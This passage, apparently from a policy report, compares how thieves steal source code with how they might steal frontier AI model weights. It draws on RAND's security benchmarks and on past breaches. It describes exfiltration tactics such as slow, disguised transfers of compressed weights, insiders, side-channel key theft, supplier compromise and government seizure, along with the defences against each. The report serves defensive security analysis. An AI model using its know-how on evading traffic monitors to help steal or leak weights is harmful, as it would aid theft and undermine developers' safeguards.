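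Published threat models therefore focus on those machines. Brown and colleagues do not specify how the intruder in their scenario, described earlier, took control of the inference server. RAND suggests that an intruder could exploit flaws in the specialised software and hardware that run AI models, which it considers less secure than the systems most programmers are used to. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a GPU flaw called LeftoverLocals that let one program read data belonging to another on the same machine, possibly including weights. RAND's experts were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks are.

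An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights, like those described earlier, would not need the harder route. Uber, for example, kept backups of user data in a less secure environment than its main service, and attackers found them.

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires developers to frequently compare the software that protects the weights with a trusted copy, which can reveal an intruder's changes. RAND also suggests decoys, such as a server holding fake weight files that no employee has a reason to open. Opening the files triggers an alarm. RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

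### Sending the files out

Code thieves have usually been able to hide their transfers in a company's ordinary traffic, because a few source files look much like an email attachment. A model of one or two terabytes is harder to hide, so sending it out may be the most visible step of the theft.

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for automatic alarms when traffic rises sharply, connections stay open unusually long, or a model sends out large amounts of text that people can't read. Brown and colleagues expect a thief to respond by sending a compressed copy of the weights slowly, disguised as answers to customers.

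RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting output. Some called it an incredibly useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. RAND still included it at SL4, where hardware limits the total data leaving a protected group of machines to a small share of the weights' size. If the limit were 5 per cent a year, a full copy would take 20 years to leave. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief's copy could be at least ten times smaller than the model in memory, which would cut the time to two years or less.

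The sceptics have a point about busy services. For a 2 TB model, a limit of 5 per cent of the model's size per year is 100 GB. If OpenAI's API sent out 3.5 TB of text a day, as estimated earlier, from 1,000 separately limited servers, each server would use up its yearly allowance in about a month. Compressing the text to 1.4 bits per token would make the allowance last almost two years, so the limit is workable only with measures that few services are known to use.

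### Staying hidden for longer

A code thief can leave with the first useful file. The intruders at F5 reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year, so the company had little to notice. Someone stealing weights through a capped connection also has to stay hidden during the weeks or months it takes to copy them.

A patient intruder may be able to keep access long enough to finish a slow transfer by getting in through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND cites research that found a typical zero-day stayed secret for five years after an attacker discovered it.

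An attacker who waits can also get an opening, because even deliberately isolated networks sometimes connect to the outside by mistake. One expert told RAND that this happened about 300 times a year on classified government networks. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, test software placed next to the weights keeps trying to contact the internet, so that defenders can find such gaps before attackers do.

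The developer's release schedule may also limit how long the thief has to copy the weights. If a new version replaces the model partway through the transfer, the parts copied from the old and new versions probably won't work together. The thief can avoid this by copying a stored version, if the developer keeps one that the thief can access.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding's method of moving documents through a notes application worked because the documents were small and still readable as PDFs. The method would fail for weights, because a trillion numbers don't fit in a notes application and a PDF of them would be larger than the original file.

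An employee can memorize know-how but not a model's weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered recruiting or deceiving people a highly feasible way for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to obtain such know-how.

Stealing weights is therefore easier for insiders who manage storage, maintain the servers or can carry equipment out of the building. One person can remove a lot of data. Harold Martin, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, took home secret documents and digital files over about twenty years. Prosecutors said investigators had seized about 50 TB of data from him, although not all of it was secret. That is as much data as 25 copies of a 2 TB model.

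An outsider may also try to recruit such a person. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would help slow it down.

Colleagues can help detect insider theft. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires training in how to report such signs, and a thorough check every six months of anyone with access to the weights. Two-person approval also helps, but mainly against employees who use the official route to the weights.

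### Encrypted files and their keys

Suppose a thief copies a 2 TB backup that the developer has encrypted with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the file looks like random data, and the thief can't run the model. There are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try.

Encryption has been less of an obstacle to stealing source code, because far more accounts can open source code than can open weights. A repository server may encrypt its disks, but it decrypts the files for anyone logged in to a programmer's account, including an intruder.

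The thief then has to also get the key or copy the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them. The key is only 32 bytes, so a limit on outbound data can't protect it. RAND makes a similar distinction for side-channel attacks, which read signals a machine gives off by accident, such as changes in its power use. Many experts thought these signals carry too little information to leak a whole model, but a key is small enough to leak this way. In one experiment that RAND cites, researchers extracted keys from a computer in another room with equipment costing about $3,000.

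Emergency access is another weakness. Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may be able to get all of an organisation's keys, even when several layers of security stop everyone else. Some of these people have little technical training and may be easier to deceive. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore forbids any way of recovering a lost key, so an organisation that loses a key also loses the copy of the model it protects.

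### Physical theft

None of the source code thefts described earlier required breaking into a building. Physical access is more useful for stealing weights, because someone who carries out a drive bypasses the network limit. RAND cites a robbery at a data centre in Chicago, where thieves overpowered a guard and took servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

A thief who carries out a drive still needs the key if the developer has properly encrypted the stored weights. Discarded drives are a problem mainly when someone has saved an unencrypted copy, and RAND found several cases of companies failing to destroy the data on drives they threw away. Specialists might instead read the weights from a running server's memory.

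At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines. Guards look for intruders about every hour and for planted devices about every month. SL4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks from the area. At SL5, any storage device that leaves the isolated network can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 GB may leave in a month by all routes combined. Copying out a 2 TB model within that limit would take more than three years.

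### Cloud operators and hardware suppliers

The SolarWinds intruders used a supplier to get into their victims' networks, but still had to find the source code themselves. A supplier to an AI developer may have much more direct access to the weights. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI therefore had to trust Microsoft's staff and systems as well as its own.

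Even an honest cloud operator can cause a loss. RAND cites ChaosDB, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Azure cloud that made it possible to take over customers' accounts remotely. An intruder who got into a cloud company's management systems might reach a developer's machines without deceiving any of the developer's employees.

A thief could also go through chip and server makers. RAND mentions a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte that revealed flaws in the built-in software of millions of servers. A supplier could also introduce a weakness on purpose. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to foreign governments. A weakness in how a chip protects its encryption keys could help a thief even if the chip itself never sends out the weights.

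States have put great effort into such routes. According to press reports cited by RAND, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet malware involved several front companies and attacks on five suppliers to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB drive. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible supplier attacks are.

RAND's SL5 benchmark allows only hardware that an AI developer makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. Few developers could make their own GPUs and network cards, so most would have to buy them from such a source.

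### Legal compulsion abroad

Some governments have required companies to show them source code in exchange for market access. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP were letting Russia review the code of security products they wanted to sell there. Such reviews typically took place in secure rooms where reviewers could not copy the code but could still look for flaws and remember them.

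The same inspection would reveal very little about a model's weights. A government that wants the model has to get a usable copy or take control of a machine running it. It might order a local data centre operator to hand over equipment, or order the developer's local staff to help and keep quiet about it.

In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud backups, according to press reports. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. An AI developer that refused a similar order might have to close a data centre or stop serving a country.

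A government can also use force. According to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND's analysis mostly assumes secret theft by a foreign state, but RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

A developer can keep the decryption keys in another country and stop sending them to a site it no longer trusts, so the machines there can't decrypt the model after a restart. But soldiers or officials who take over a running server will find the weights already decrypted. The developer would probably notice an open seizure, but might not hear of a secret order to the site's operator.

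### Large thefts on ordinary connections

Thieves have stolen terabytes of other data remotely. In 2013, the security company Mandiant reported that APT1, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese military, took 6.5 TB of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. That averages about 2 Mbit/s, less than many home connections can send. The group kept access to its victims for almost a year on average.

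In March 2019, the FBI told Citrix, an American software company, that intruders had got into its network. Citrix later found that the intruders had intermittent access for about five months. Resecurity, an outside security company, claimed they had taken at least 6 TB, but Citrix did not confirm this.

The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, were apparently much faster. They got in on 12 February 2024, and the company later found that data had left its network between 17 and 20 February. The criminals claimed to have 6 TB and may have exaggerated, but the company confirmed the theft of a substantial amount of data.

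The last column in the table shows how long a 2 TB model would take at the same average speed.

| Case | Reported volume | Period | Source of the volume | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim of APT1, reported 2013 | 6.5 TB, compressed | 10 months | Mandiant | About 3 months |
| Citrix, 2018–2019 | At least 6 TB | About 5 months | Resecurity; not confirmed | About 7 weeks |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | 6 TB | 4 days | The criminals | About 32 hours |

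Some well-known totals are less relevant because they combine many thefts. In 2018, US prosecutors accused nine Iranians of stealing more than 31 TB of academic data and intellectual property over several years. The data allegedly came from more than 300 universities and dozens of other organisations, an average of under 100 GB each.

Unlike someone copying a model, the thieves in the table could have stopped early and still had useful documents. But these cases show that companies can miss the loss of several terabytes or notice it too late to prevent it.

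An AI developer might find such a loss even harder to spot than these companies did, because it regularly moves training data, checkpoints and finished models between its data centres over fast links. If it sends a new 2 TB version to ten regions every week, those transfers alone total 20 TB, and a stolen copy would add only a tenth. To address this, RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy in advance, and requires a record of how many copies they allowed.

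Large stores of data can also become public by accident. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token gave access to more files than intended. A similar mistake with an unencrypted model could let an outsider download it without breaking into the developer's network.

### When a thief has to adapt

A thief has to change tactics because of the weights' size only if the developer limits outbound traffic or watches it closely enough to stop a large transfer. Otherwise, the thief can send a 2 TB model over a fast office line in a few hours. Capping only the researchers' tools isn't enough, because a thief may find another connection.

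RAND's benchmarks don't require developers to close this gap until SL4. The output limit at SL3 covers only some of the ways staff can work with the weights, and SL4 extends it to every connection. If leading developers are at about SL3, as the outside estimate cited earlier suggests, some may not yet have a limit that would stop an intruder on an inference server.

The other obstacles also depend on the developer. If the developer leaves a stray copy on a poorly protected server, the usual collection tactics are enough. A thief can use a stolen file immediately if it is unencrypted or stored next to its key.

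The tactics also depend on the model's size. A smaller model from the same family, at 60 GB, is less than twice the size of the Microsoft archive that Lapsus$ published. A thief could copy it with much the same tactics used for source code, unless the cap was very tight or the developer had locked down the servers.

### The tactics compared

No theft of a closed frontier model has been confirmed, so the entries marked "adapted" are based on threat models, comparable thefts and the properties of the files. They apply to developers that have the relevant defence in place.

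| Tactic | Unchanged or adapted | Deciding property | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff or stealing passwords | Unchanged | Both targets are behind ordinary accounts | High |
| Getting in through tainted software | Unchanged | Both kinds of company depend on outside software | High |
| Moving between machines and accounts | Mostly unchanged | Weights are on servers, so the destination differs | Moderate |
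| Searching code for passwords and keys | Unchanged | A small secret may open the way to the weights | High |
| Copying files with a developer's account | Adapted: reach cluster storage or an inference server | Few accounts can open the weights | High, if there are no stray copies |
| Hiding the transfer in ordinary traffic | Adapted: send a smaller copy slowly | Weights are large | High with a tight cap; low without one |
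| Staying hidden for a long time | Adapted: stay hidden during the transfer too | A partial copy may be useless | Moderate |
| Copying documents into personal notes | Adapted: use administrative or physical access | Weights are large and people can't read them | High |
| Taking a stored file | Adapted: obtain the key too | The file and its key are in different places | High |
| Carrying out drives or opening servers | Adapted: more useful than for code | A network cap doesn't cover physical removal | Moderate |
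| Going through a cloud or hardware supplier | Adapted: a route to the weights as well as a way in | Suppliers run or build the machines that hold the weights | Moderate for cloud operators; low for hardware |
| Using a government's legal powers | Adapted: demand a copy or a machine instead of an inspection | Reading weights reveals little | Low |
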